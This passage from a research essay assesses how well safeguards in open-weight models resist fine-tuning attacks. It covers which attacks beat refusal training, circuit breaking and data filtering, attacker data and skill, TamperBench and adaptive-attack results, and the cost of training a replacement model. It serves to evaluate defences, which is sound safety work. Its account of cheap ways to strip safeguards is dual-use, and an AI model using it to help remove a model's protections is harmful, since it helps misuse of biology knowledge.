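The experiment does establish that a step count does not measure how much knowledge a model is missing. Two smaller experiments in the paper support this. In one, the team removed a skill from a small language model and then rescaled the model, which cut the number of steps needed to recover the skill from 280 to 25, though in a single run. In the other, they attached a small trainable block to a frozen model and shrank the block's inputs. With inputs a fiftieth of their original size, the median number of steps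 needed to learn a news-sorting task rose from 1 to 306, although every version gave identical outputs at the start. Raising the learning rate to match restores the original speed exactly.

A developer could therefore raise a safeguard's step count, even by accident, without making the model any safer. An attacker who tried several learning rates or rescalings would easily remove much of that improvement. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* holds for the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, but other attacks may succeed in fewer steps.

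### Defenders' numbers and other people's tests

Casper and colleagues write that the best defence withstood several hundred attack steps in second-party tests, which are run by researchers who did not build the defence. *TamperBench* contrasts this with defenders' reports of thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues gave the defenders' figure in examples, not steps.

With a batch size of 64, 300 steps cover 19,200 examples, so a defender who reports tens of thousands of examples and a tester who reports several hundred steps could be describing the same result. O'Brien and colleagues also use units inconsistently, writing in one place that existing methods fail within several hundred steps and in another that the best methods resist dozens or hundreds of examples.

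There is still good evidence that defenders overestimate their methods. The clearest example is TAR, where both sides counted steps and the figure fell from 5,000 to hundreds after outside testing. But the general contrast doesn't measure the size of the overestimate, because its two figures are in different units.

Newer evidence has not raised the second-party figure. In his November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that current techniques withstand a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at best, and that curating the training data improves this about tenfold. By these rough numbers, filtering would withstand around 2,000 steps, well below the 10,000 in the study he co-led. *TamperBench*, from February 2026, found at least one attack against each of the 21 models it tested that produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. But it mainly tests refusals, and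 it reports how harmful a model becomes, not how many steps that takes. The rescaling experiment is a second-party test of filtering, but it is too short to confirm or refute the 10,000-step figure.

Published step counts can also overstate how long an attack needs to run. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues lists how long each attack ran, but some attacks continued well after they had succeeded. A safeguard that faced a 1,000-step attack may have failed after 50. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) introduces a testing framework that monitors the model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, so testers can see when a safeguard fails. Tests like this could report the operations used up to that point.

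Large developers publish even less. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. According to O'Brien and colleagues, OpenAI described these attacks as extensive but did not give the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how much compute the attacks used.

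### Failed attempts and tuning runs

The 34 chip-hours in *Deep Ignorance* cover one run with settings already chosen. A real attacker may have to find those settings first. If an attacker ran 40 trials of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, as *TamperBench* does with its own attacks, and completed every trial, the search would take 1,360 chip-hours and cost about $4,100 at $3 per chip-hour. It would use 2.2% as many operations as pretraining, compared with 0.055% for one run. Including the search therefore changes the estimate far more than choosing between the published dollar estimates does.

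An attacker probably needs fewer than forty full runs, because they can abandon bad settings early, try them first on a smaller model, or start from settings in published research. Chance failures increase the compute needed. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average, plus some way of telling which one worked.

The compute used to search for a working attack should probably be counted for the first person who breaks a safeguard, because that person has to do the search. Leaving it out makes the safeguard look weaker than it is against someone starting from nothing. Rosati and colleagues also say that the tuning budget matters when comparing recovery times. A useful report would give the compute for the successful run and for the whole search separately, since a single total doesn't show how much of the work others can reuse.

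Failed attempts can make the first successful attack forty times as expensive without raising the cost of the second, because later attackers can reuse nearly all of the first attacker's work. Once someone publishes the settings that worked, the next attacker only has to repeat the successful run, and once someone uploads the modified weights, everyone else only has to download them.

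## Specifying the attacker's data and expertise

An attacker who can rent two chips for a day still needs training data and the skill to use it. Threat models seldom set limits on either. The threat model in TAR gives an example number of fine-tuning steps, but readers have to look at the paper's tests to find out what data the attackers had.

### Four levels of data access

Tampering experiments give the attacker anything from no relevant text to a specialist library. The table lists four common levels, with one experiment for each:

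| Attacker's data | Experiment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles | Circuit breaking failed, filtering held |
| A few harmful examples | *TamperBench* fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 64 examples | Harmfulness reached 0.93 out of 1 |
| Public scientific text | Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless biology text | Most of the lost WMDP biology score came back |
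| A curated, access-controlled corpus | O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 24,453 biology papers | Circuit breaking failed early, filtered models stayed below the unfiltered one |

The papers in the last row come from the team behind the WMDP benchmark, which shares them only with people who register.

Sixty-four examples are plenty to overcome a model's refusals but do very little to restore knowledge it lacks. Refusals don't seem to hold up better in larger models. In the same experiment, the 8-billion-parameter version of the Llama model reached 0.83, which was lower than the larger version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

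Harmful examples do make a difference, though. In *TamperBench*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness score was 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after deliberately malicious attacks. An attacker with no harmful data can also manipulate the prompt or the model's internal activity without changing the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that this takes far fewer resources for people who host the model themselves.

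### How the data changes which safeguard looks better

*Deep Ignorance* best illustrates why a threat model has to state the attacker's level of data access, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked the same models at several levels.

They repeated their fine-tuning attack with the same settings on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of biology papers. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, even though the new text did not cover the restricted subject. The filtered models' scores did not change. Circuit breaking probably leaves the knowledge in the weights and only disrupts the model's access to it, so almost any further training can restore that access. Filtered models lack the knowledge, and the Wikipedia articles do not supply it.

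An organisation that fine-tunes a circuit-broken model on its own internal documents could therefore undo the safeguard by accident. An attacker could do so deliberately with similar data, which is among the easiest to obtain.

Giving the attacker a few relevant examples partly reverses the ranking of the two safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved biology questions into the prompt, without any training, circuit breaking held up better than filtering. They also tried an attack that adjusts the model's internal activity, using 32 questions to find the adjustment. The filtered models were surprisingly vulnerable to it on multiple-choice questions, but not when they had to rate each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice tests instead of biology. Models with both safeguards resisted these attacks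 better than models with filtering alone.

An attacker with an encyclopedia defeats circuit breaking but makes no progress against filtering, while an attacker with 16 good questions does better against filtering than against circuit breaking. A developer who tested against only one of these attackers would pick the wrong safeguard for the other.

### Information in the prompt

An attacker can also give the model a document along with a question. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They instructed Claude to write questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model took the test with and without the abstracts.

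The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but those that also had circuit breaking did not, since circuit breaking interferes with the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, none of the defences held. This is not very surprising given the other results, because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the abstracts supply the knowledge the filtered models lack.

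It is harder to tell how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it, in which case the model adds little. Their questions can't test that argument, because anyone with the abstract was meant to be able to answer them. The result shows that a filtered model can answer questions about a biology abstract it is given, which is much easier than combining forty papers into a working plan.

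Someone also has to find the right papers. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models. If so, a model that lacks biology knowledge would be a poor research assistant even with a search engine, and filtering would still have some value against an attacker with internet access. A realistic threat model includes such attackers, since anyone who can download a model can also download papers.

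### Is good training data scarce?

O'Brien and colleagues think data may hinder attackers more than compute, mainly because data is more expensive. They estimate that a good training set could cost tens of thousands of dollars, plus a lot of experts' time, based on the WMDP team's report of spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. The compute for their own attack cost about $100.

This estimate could be much too high or much too low. Part of the $200,000 paid for thousands of test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. But the WMDP papers are a fairly harmless stand-in for material on actual weapons, which would be harder to find and to judge. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that little is known about how the effort spent on such a dataset affects an attack's success. An attacker might get most of the benefit from a dataset put together in a weekend.

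A real attacker would probably also learn less per page from whatever material they could gather than from the WMDP papers, which match the test questions unusually well.

Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, are more cautious in a later review. They write that it is unclear how much of a bottleneck obtaining training data can be, and even whether anyone can build enough tamper resistance into a model to impose a real barrier.

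Whether scarce data limits an attacker probably depends on the safeguard. Data is not scarce for attacks on refusal training, because a few dozen examples are enough. It is not very scarce for attacks on unlearning either. Harmless biology text was enough for Qi and colleagues, and no developer can count on that being hard to get. The attacker has to find the restricted material itself only if the model never learned it. A developer who argues that scarce data protects a safeguard therefore needs evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, which a low score before an attack does not provide.

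### Training data written by other models

An attacker who has trouble collecting specialist text might have a capable model write it. The effort is no longer much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP biology collection twice, though for a different purpose.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a model false biology would protect it better than teaching it none. They rewrote documents in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other was drastically altered and full of references to high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last phase of pretraining. The resulting models seemed slightly slower to learn the restricted material during attacks, but the team found no compelling evidence of an improvement over filtering alone.

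Fine-tuning a filtered model on the false documents often raised its score on the biology questions, which is surprising because a model should not learn true facts from false documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better.

If an attacker fine-tunes a filtered model on substitute data written by another model and the WMDP score goes up, the text may have supplied real knowledge, or it may have been nonsense with the right vocabulary. A higher score is consistent with both. Experiments with model-written data would need a better test than multiple choice to show whether lack of access to the original data still limits attackers.

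Training data generated by another model is also of limited use. If that model can provide the restricted material and does not refuse to, the attacker could question it directly. Training the safeguarded model on its answers makes sense only if the safeguarded model is better at something else, such as planning or using tools.

Models are more likely to help with public material, where the information already exists and the main expense is labour. They can sort papers by relevance, summarise them and turn them into exercises. Much of a dataset's estimated cost of tens of thousands of dollars is experts' time, and models increasingly do this sort of work. It seems reasonable to assume that the cost is already falling, though no one has measured how fast.

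The attacker still has to check that the training text and the finished model's answers are correct. This takes enough knowledge of biology to tell good virology from bad, which is separate from the skill needed to modify a model.

### Small changes that overturned claims of durability

Possible attackers vary widely in machine learning skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. The most skilled attackers are as capable as the developer's own staff, such as the OpenAI team behind *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

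A safe's rating is defined for a burglar with limited tools and time but no limit on skill. For the TL-15 rating, which Qi and colleagues give as an example, the burglar is an expert.

Tests of early tamper-resistant models unintentionally did the reverse. They gave the attacker plenty of steps but ran the attack less skilfully than a practised person would have. Qi and colleagues (2024) still provide the clearest demonstration of this problem, although their work is now mainly of historical interest because it covers two defences from that year, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (2024), trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions resembles random noise. In the original tests, a RepNoise model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

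The original code turned off shuffling, so every run used the examples in the same order and produced the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three main learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as a model without the defence.

Next they replaced the original training program, which the RepNoise team had written themselves, with the standard one from Hugging Face. The attacks succeeded more consistently, and the protected model was as vulnerable as the unprotected one. TAR was similarly fragile. One attack from the original tests sometimes failed, but it succeeded consistently after they changed two routine settings for how the learning rate varies during a run.

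An appendix to *Representation Noising* had already reported that, at the same learning rate, the defence survived three passes over the harmful data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another. The main paper omits averages over seeds because the results varied so much. The appendix also describes an attack with a higher learning rate that defeated the defence.

Running an attack five times takes patience but little skill, and a standard training program is easier to use than a custom one. In the RepNoise case, an amateur with the usual tools would have been more dangerous than the attacker in the original tests. Attackers can therefore do better than a published attack without being experts.

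### Automatic search in place of skill

An experienced attacker can judge which settings are worth trying. *TamperBench* replaces that judgment with a program that runs 40 trials of an attack and uses the result of each to choose the settings for the next.

The benchmark covers 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence. Of the nine attacks, two fine-tune on harmless data, six fine-tune on harmful data in different ways, and one manipulates the model's internal activity without changing the weights. Each combination of model and attack gets 40 trials, for a total of 7,560.

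No model withstood all nine attacks, even with the 10% limit on lost ability. The most effective attack, a specialised kind of fine-tuning that sets the model's goals against each other, averaged a harmfulness score of 0.84 and came first on 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it used a low-rank method. An attacker who had read the research and chose the best method would therefore gain 0.02 or 0.03 on average over one who used ordinary fine-tuning and let a program pick the settings.

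Defences did little to change this. *TamperBench* rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. One of the defences, CRL, reduced the harm from fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26. That is useful to a company that wants to adapt a model safely, but under malicious attack the score with CRL was 0.85, the same as with no defence.

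The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the limit on lost ability is checked on a sample of 560 questions. For a model that gets 45% right, the 10% limit is 4.5 percentage points and the standard error is about 2 points, so a few models that lost too much ability may have passed by luck. Choosing the most harmful of 40 results also favours those that look more harmful by chance. These effects could shift a score by a few hundredths, but not from safe to unsafe.

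A more important limitation is that the experiments test only refusals. Automatic search finds good settings but doesn't supply missing facts, so the results are strong evidence that a lack of skill doesn't stop attackers from removing refusals, but weak evidence about safeguards that remove knowledge from the model.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences for image classifiers withstood standard attacks but failed against tailored ones, so researchers in that field learned long ago to test against adaptive attackers. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), the first version of *A Few Steps Further*, brought the same approach to tamper resistance.

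Zloczower and colleagues sorted the fifteen defences in their survey, ten of them from 2025 or later, into two groups. Most try to prevent harmful fine-tuning from making progress. The rest let the fine-tuning succeed but make the model lose its general abilities in the process. Zloczower and colleagues argue that both types have the same weakness, because they hide or misdirect the route to harmful behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. Earlier tests missed this because the simulated attacker pursued only harmfulness, whereas a real attacker also wants a model that works. Attacks designed for both aims defeated every defence tested. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mainly stop the attacks they were designed against.

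An attacker doesn't need the expertise it took to design those attacks, because one research group has already done that work and anyone can read the paper. Attackers can learn about the defences just as easily, because their inventors publish how they work. Keeping a method secret would help only a little, since an attacker who has the weights can experiment on them unobserved for as long as they like.

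The revised version of the paper further weakens the case that expertise matters. The attacker mostly fine-tuned for longer, and all 72 runs made the model more harmful, although a better designed attack might have done less damage to the model's abilities. Expertise seems to improve the quality of the resulting model more than the chance that the attack works.

All fifteen defences adjust a model that already has the unwanted behaviour or knowledge, rather than filtering the pretraining data. The rescaling method of Rosati and colleagues is the closest thing to an adaptive attack on filtering. It sped up relearning but still depended on having the right data.

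### AI agents as engineers

An attacker without machine-learning skills can now have an AI agent, a model that works through a task by writing and running code on its own, do much of the engineering. A fine-tuning attack on a well-known model is a small, well-documented software project that involves formatting the data, starting the training, fixing whatever breaks and comparing the results. Agents routinely do such work for legitimate customers, and AI companies are trying to automate far harder parts of AI research.

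Agents have safeguards too, so a closed model may refuse to help and its provider may close the attacker's account. This hinders openly harmful requests, but most fine-tuning is legitimate and fine-tuning jobs look much alike. An attacker can also use an open-weight agent that no longer refuses, so each tampered model could help the attacker tamper with the next.

How much agents help with tampering is not well measured. Researchers wrote the attacks in *TamperBench*, so the results don't show how well an agent would do unaided. But people will keep using released weights for years while agents improve, so a threat model that assumes attackers can't write training code won't hold for long. The assumption that attackers can't judge biology is more likely to hold, at least for those who would have to trust the agent on the biology too.

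Defenders can use agents too. Before releasing a model, a developer could use them to attack it in hundreds of ways. Such testing would have caught the problems that Qi and colleagues found in RepNoise and TAR. Agents still help attackers more, because the developer has to finish testing before release, while attackers can keep trying afterward.

### The first attacker and the next user

Even if tampering took rare skill, one skilled person who uploaded the altered model would be enough.

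This happens on a large scale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that somebody has removed the safeguards. Many were still available in November, although Hugging Face had taken down one that its maker marketed for cyberattacks. Casper's earlier figure of about 7,000 used a different definition, so comparing the two doesn't show that the total has fallen.

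A count of models is an imperfect measure of the danger because people choose the tags themselves, several entries can be copies of the same model in different formats, and some altered models are probably worse than the originals. The count also doesn't show who uses the models. The evidence from image generation is clearer. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

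The figures for *Deep Ignorance* give a rough idea of how far apart the costs can be. Suppose that a suitable dataset costs $20,000, at the low end of "tens of thousands", and that the attacker runs the full attack 40 times to find good settings, at $3 per chip-hour:

| Person | What they pay for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker | Dataset and 40 runs | about $24,000 |
| Someone who has the dataset and the settings | One run | about $100 |
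| Someone who downloads the altered model | The download | close to nothing |

These sums exclude wages and the cost of running the model, which everyone pays, including people who use it as intended. They also make the attack look more successful than it was, since it did not fully restore the filtered models. Even so, the first attacker's largest expense is the dataset, which others can reuse.

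The remark by Bengio and colleagues about users who lack skill or incentive covers two very different cases. A user's lack of incentive offers protection for as long as it lasts, but a lack of skill stops offering protection once someone else publishes the result of a successful attack.

A threat model should therefore normally estimate the next user's cost. The first attacker's cost matters mainly because it affects how soon an altered copy appears. If a safeguard costs $24,000 to remove and somebody publishes the result after four months, the safeguard has delayed everyone else by four months, and after that they only need to download the altered copy. For refusals, the delay is short. The hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss are a fair indication of what to expect for any popular model.

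The resources the first attacker needs are sometimes the right measure to use. A group that wants a weapon has good reason to work in secret, and if no one else restores the same ability, each such group needs those resources in full. This is more plausible for specialised knowledge than for refusals. Many people remove refusals because they find them annoying, so a malicious user can rely on work already done by people who mean no harm. Far fewer people have any reason to restore detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses.

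Casper and colleagues note that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones. A university laboratory might well fine-tune a filtered model on virology papers to make it useful again, then publish it for colleagues. That laboratory would count as the first attacker in the threat model, even though it meant no harm. Developers who rely on the resources the first attacker needs should explain why nobody, including people with good intentions, would publish the altered model.

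## The from-scratch standard: should tampering cost as much as training a new model?

Nobody has to use the released weights. Someone who finds a safeguard too expensive to remove can train a comparable model without it. Under the from-scratch standard, a safeguard has worked if tampering costs about as much as that training. The argument runs:

- An attacker takes the cheapest route to the harmful ability.
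- Training a comparable model without the safeguard is always possible in principle.
- Therefore no safeguard can add protection beyond the cost of that training, and one that reaches it has done all it can.

Raising the cost of removing a safeguard above the cost of training a comparable model adds no protection, because the attacker would train a new model instead. If a comparable model costs $10 million to train, a safeguard that costs $50 million to remove protects no better than one that costs $10 million to remove.

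The conclusion follows, but the most a safeguard can achieve is not necessarily a sensible requirement, and the actual maximum may be far below the cost of training a new model.

### From a research goal to a risk framework

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed models so costly to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". They compared the released model with one of the same design whose weights are still random. When data is scarce, the attacker's advantage from using the released model is the difference between the two models' scores after training on the same examples. When data is plentiful, it is the difference in the compute needed to reach the same score, p:

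compute saved = C(random weights, p) − C(released weights, p)

C includes the search for settings that work. If the random model needs 1,000 chip-hours and the released one needs 34, the attacker saves 966 chip-hours. A safeguard meets the standard when the saving is zero or less.

Henderson and colleagues tested only the version for scarce data, on a very small language model, BERT-tiny. They wanted the model to identify a person's profession from a short biography but to resist learning to identify gender. Even after trying 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings, the simulated attacker did about as badly as if it had started from random weights. But the approach didn't transfer well to large language models. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a similar training objective while developing TAR, it disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered.

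*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) made the standard an explicit design goal for image models, requiring that fine-tuning a protected model for a restricted task take at least as many resources as training a model for that task from scratch. It says the attacker has "partial success" if fine-tuning the protected model produces a better model than training from scratch, but a worse one than fine-tuning an unprotected model. *SOPHON* reports reaching the from-scratch level on small image classifiers and generators, against three fine-tuning methods.

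Work on language models relies on the ceiling more loosely. Tamirisa and colleagues use it only to exclude the best-equipped attackers from their threat model, and don't claim that TAR resists everyone else. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026), which makes an image generator scramble edits of protected pictures, likewise treats training a replacement as out of scope. The Effective Altruism Forum essay that priced the *Deep Ignorance* attack at about $200 uses training cost to estimate how much protection even a perfect safeguard could give.

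The standard also appears in policy documents. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework describes a family of training methods meant to make removing a safeguard "more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning". This is a research goal, not a condition for release.

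### Who could train a replacement?

Few attackers could afford to train a replacement model, and most developers withhold the data and code needed to do so.

Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences, is about as easy to reproduce as a large model can be, because Brixi, Durrant and colleagues released its training code and data along with the weights (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). But training it took several months on more than 2,000 H100 chips, with help from Nvidia's researchers, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. Repeating that would take a well-funded organisation, even with the code and data.

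The from-scratch standard is stricter than necessary to stop most attackers. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and tampering with it costs 1% of that. The safeguard falls far short of the standard, but an attacker still needs $3 million, which would stop nearly everyone. No safeguard in the weights would stop a government or large company that could train the model itself. Meeting the full standard rather than 1% of it therefore matters only for attackers with budgets between $3 million and $300 million.

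Training a model from scratch is also easier to restrict and detect than tampering with an existing one. Henderson and colleagues point out that export controls on AI chips can hinder pretraining but not small-scale adaptation of an available model. Thousands of chips running for months are easier to notice than two chips running for a day. Forcing an attacker to train a model could therefore provide more protection than the added cost alone. This advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that detecting training to a given level of capability requires monitoring ever smaller amounts of compute.

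### General ability comes with the download

Most of the compute used to train a language model goes toward general abilities, such as understanding text, reasoning and following instructions. An open-weight release has to include these abilities, since they are why people want the model. An attacker therefore only has to train the abilities that are missing. This is why the attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could make substantial progress with 0.055% of the pretraining compute.

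Filtering can't meet the from-scratch standard, even if it works perfectly. If the 8% of documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed with their strict filter were of average length, an attacker who had all of them could train the filtered model on them for about 8% of the cost of pretraining, or about $3,800 for a model that costs $47,000 to pretrain. The resulting model should be roughly as capable as an unfiltered one, though learning the removed material last might work somewhat better or worse than learning it along with everything else. An attacker who skipped the harmless documents that the filter had removed would pay less.

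To raise the cost further, a safeguard would have to make the attacker lose the model's general ability too, and pay to rebuild it. This is the idea behind self-destructing models, but Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reset and retrain part of the network, losing only some of the original pretraining. The attacker could also use the released model to write general training text for a new one. Tse and colleagues include this technique, called distillation, among the attacks that developers should consider before release. Even an attacker who starts with random weights can therefore benefit from the release, and may pay less than the original developer did.

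### One ability or the whole model?

The argument from cost compares tampering with training a comparable model, but an attacker may want only one of the model's abilities. The most a safeguard can then make the attacker spend is the cost of training a model with that ability, however poor it is at everything else. Deng and colleagues use this narrower comparison in their experiments, where "from scratch" means training for the restricted task alone.

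How much the distinction matters depends on whether a model can learn the ability without first learning general skills. A language model trained from random weights on only the 305 million tokens of biology papers used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack would barely learn to write, let alone answer difficult biology questions. It would first need to train on a great deal of ordinary text. Specialised models need less general ability, so the ceiling for them can be much lower.

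Genomic models offer some evidence of how much lower the cost of training from scratch could be. *Beyond Conditional Computation* (2026) describes Gengram-10B, a model that uses about 2.9 billion weights for each token and was competitive with far larger models after training on 200 billion tokens. By the standard formula, its training took 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/650 as many as that of Evo 2, which has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Despite this difference, Gengram outperformed Evo 2 at telling primate DNA from that of other mammals. At the efficiency of pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*, training Gengram would take about 2,300 chip-hours and cost $7,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The real cost was probably higher, because models that use only some of their weights at a time tend to run less efficiently.

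That task and the others on which Gengram did especially well were classification tasks, so they don't show that a $7,000 model could generate whole genomes, as Evo 2 can. But if an attacker needed only this kind of ability, the cost of training Evo 2 would overstate the ceiling by a factor of several hundred.

Evo 2 also has a safeguard. Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. As intended, the model is poor at predicting such sequences, and its scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins work. Restoring this ability would require teaching the model about only one class of genome, without repeating its training on the rest of life. The cost of training Evo 2 is therefore an upper limit on the cost of undoing this safeguard, rather than an estimate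 of it.

### How fast the ceiling falls

Training a model to a given level of ability costs less every year. The forum essay gives Evo 2 as an example, estimating that it cost about $10 million to train.

That estimate is plausible. If "several months" means three, 2,000 chips would have run for 4.3 million chip-hours. That would cost about $8.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $13 million at $3. An estimate based on the number of operations, 2.2 × 10²⁴, is lower. At the efficiency of the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining, that many operations would take about 1.5 million chip-hours and cost $4.5 million at $3 per chip-hour.

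Training gets cheaper in two ways. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and better methods need fewer operations to reach the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observes that the two gains multiply. The essay assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by a factor of 3, so the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. The time it takes to fall to a given level is:

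years = ln(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

A drop from $10 million to $100,000 is hundredfold, and ln(100) is 4.61. With hardware gains alone, the drop takes 4.61 ÷ 0.336 = 13.7 years. With both gains, it takes 4.61 ÷ 1.435 = 3.2 years. The essay's estimate of about four years for the second case is a little too long.

Newer evidence suggests a faster decline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The table shows what this and other estimates imply for Evo 2. The second row uses the rates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and the last uses the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

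| Hardware gain per year | Gain from better methods | Combined | Years from $10 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | none | 1.4× | 13.7 |
| 1.3× | 3× | 3.9× | 3.4 |
| 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 3.2 |
| 1.4× | 6× | 8.4× | 2.2 |
| 1.4× | 50× | 70× | 1.1 |

The wait depends less on the starting price than on how fast training costs fall. Assuming Evo 2 cost $5 million instead of $10 million would shorten the wait by about six months if costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, and by about two years if only hardware improves.

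Some of this time has already passed, since Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025. By December 2026, training a model with the same capability would cost about $5.5 million with hardware gains alone, $760,000 if the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, and $220,000 if it falls by a factor of 8.4. These are projections, and nobody appears to have checked them by training such a model again.

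Even a safeguard that met the from-scratch standard perfectly could stop fewer attackers each year. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of both tampering and training, so the two costs could stay equal for years while both became affordable to many more people.

### How far to trust the projection

The sixfold figure depends on a quantity that is difficult to measure. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The training recipe is the same within each family, so differences in capability should come from compute. On average, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 points. The best models improved by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained. Matching a year of that improvement with compute alone would take e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about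 6, times as much compute.

Of the three families, the first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of about 5 and 4 times, while Llama 3.1 implies about 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. At the rates from the two older families alone, the cost of training Evo 2 would fall to $100,000 after 2.4 to 2.7 years, which is still sooner than the essay's rates imply. The full range runs from no gain to 50 times a year. With no gain, only hardware improves, and the wait is again 13.7 years.

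Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this. If methods improve mainly at the largest scale, the gains would help a cheap imitation less.

Applying the figure to Evo 2 adds more uncertainty. The benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics and coding, and progress in these may not carry over to modelling DNA. Many recent gains in language models also come from reasoning at length before answering. Estimates of training compute leave out the extra compute this uses every time the model runs. Finally, an attacker benefits only from methods that are public or built into available software, and leading developers keep many of theirs secret.

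Progress could also be faster than past rates suggest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2025 that automating AI research could speed up algorithmic progress, and AI now does a growing share of that research. Progress tends to come in jumps, so a single new method could bring the date forward by years.

Planning around 2.2 years as if it were a forecast would be a mistake, but every estimate of algorithmic progress above the bottom of the range brings Evo 2's training cost down to $100,000 well before hardware gains alone would. A developer who expects the ceiling to stay high for a decade is relying on the most favourable assumption.

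### An upper bound, not a release test

The from-scratch standard is sound as an upper bound. It rules out claims that a safeguard can protect a capability indefinitely, and it gives developers a reason not to spend money on protection that an attacker could avoid by training a new model.

The from-scratch standard is also a reasonable research target. Expressing the cost of tampering as a share of the training cost lets researchers compare safeguards on models of different sizes. A method that raised the share from 0.05% to 5% would be a major advance, though still far below the full cost of training. Researchers should also report the cost in dollars, because a large relative improvement can still leave an attack cheap. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, one pass over 73 paintings was enough to remove the protection from an ordinary protected model. Their improved version still held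 after 20 passes, which they call "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

The standard has serious problems as a release test. Confirming that tampering costs as much as training means spending that much on an attack, which would be feasible for a model that costs $47,000 to pretrain but not for one that costs $300 million. For the expensive model, testers would have to extrapolate from much smaller attacks, and they have little theory to base this on. Rosati and colleagues construct a model that contains no information about a task and still learns it in a single training step.

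Current safeguards would also all fail the test by a wide margin, so it would hardly distinguish between them. Refusal training, which a few dozen examples can undo, would fail along with filtering, which withstands far larger attacks. A developer applying the test strictly could not use any existing safeguard to justify releasing a dangerous model.

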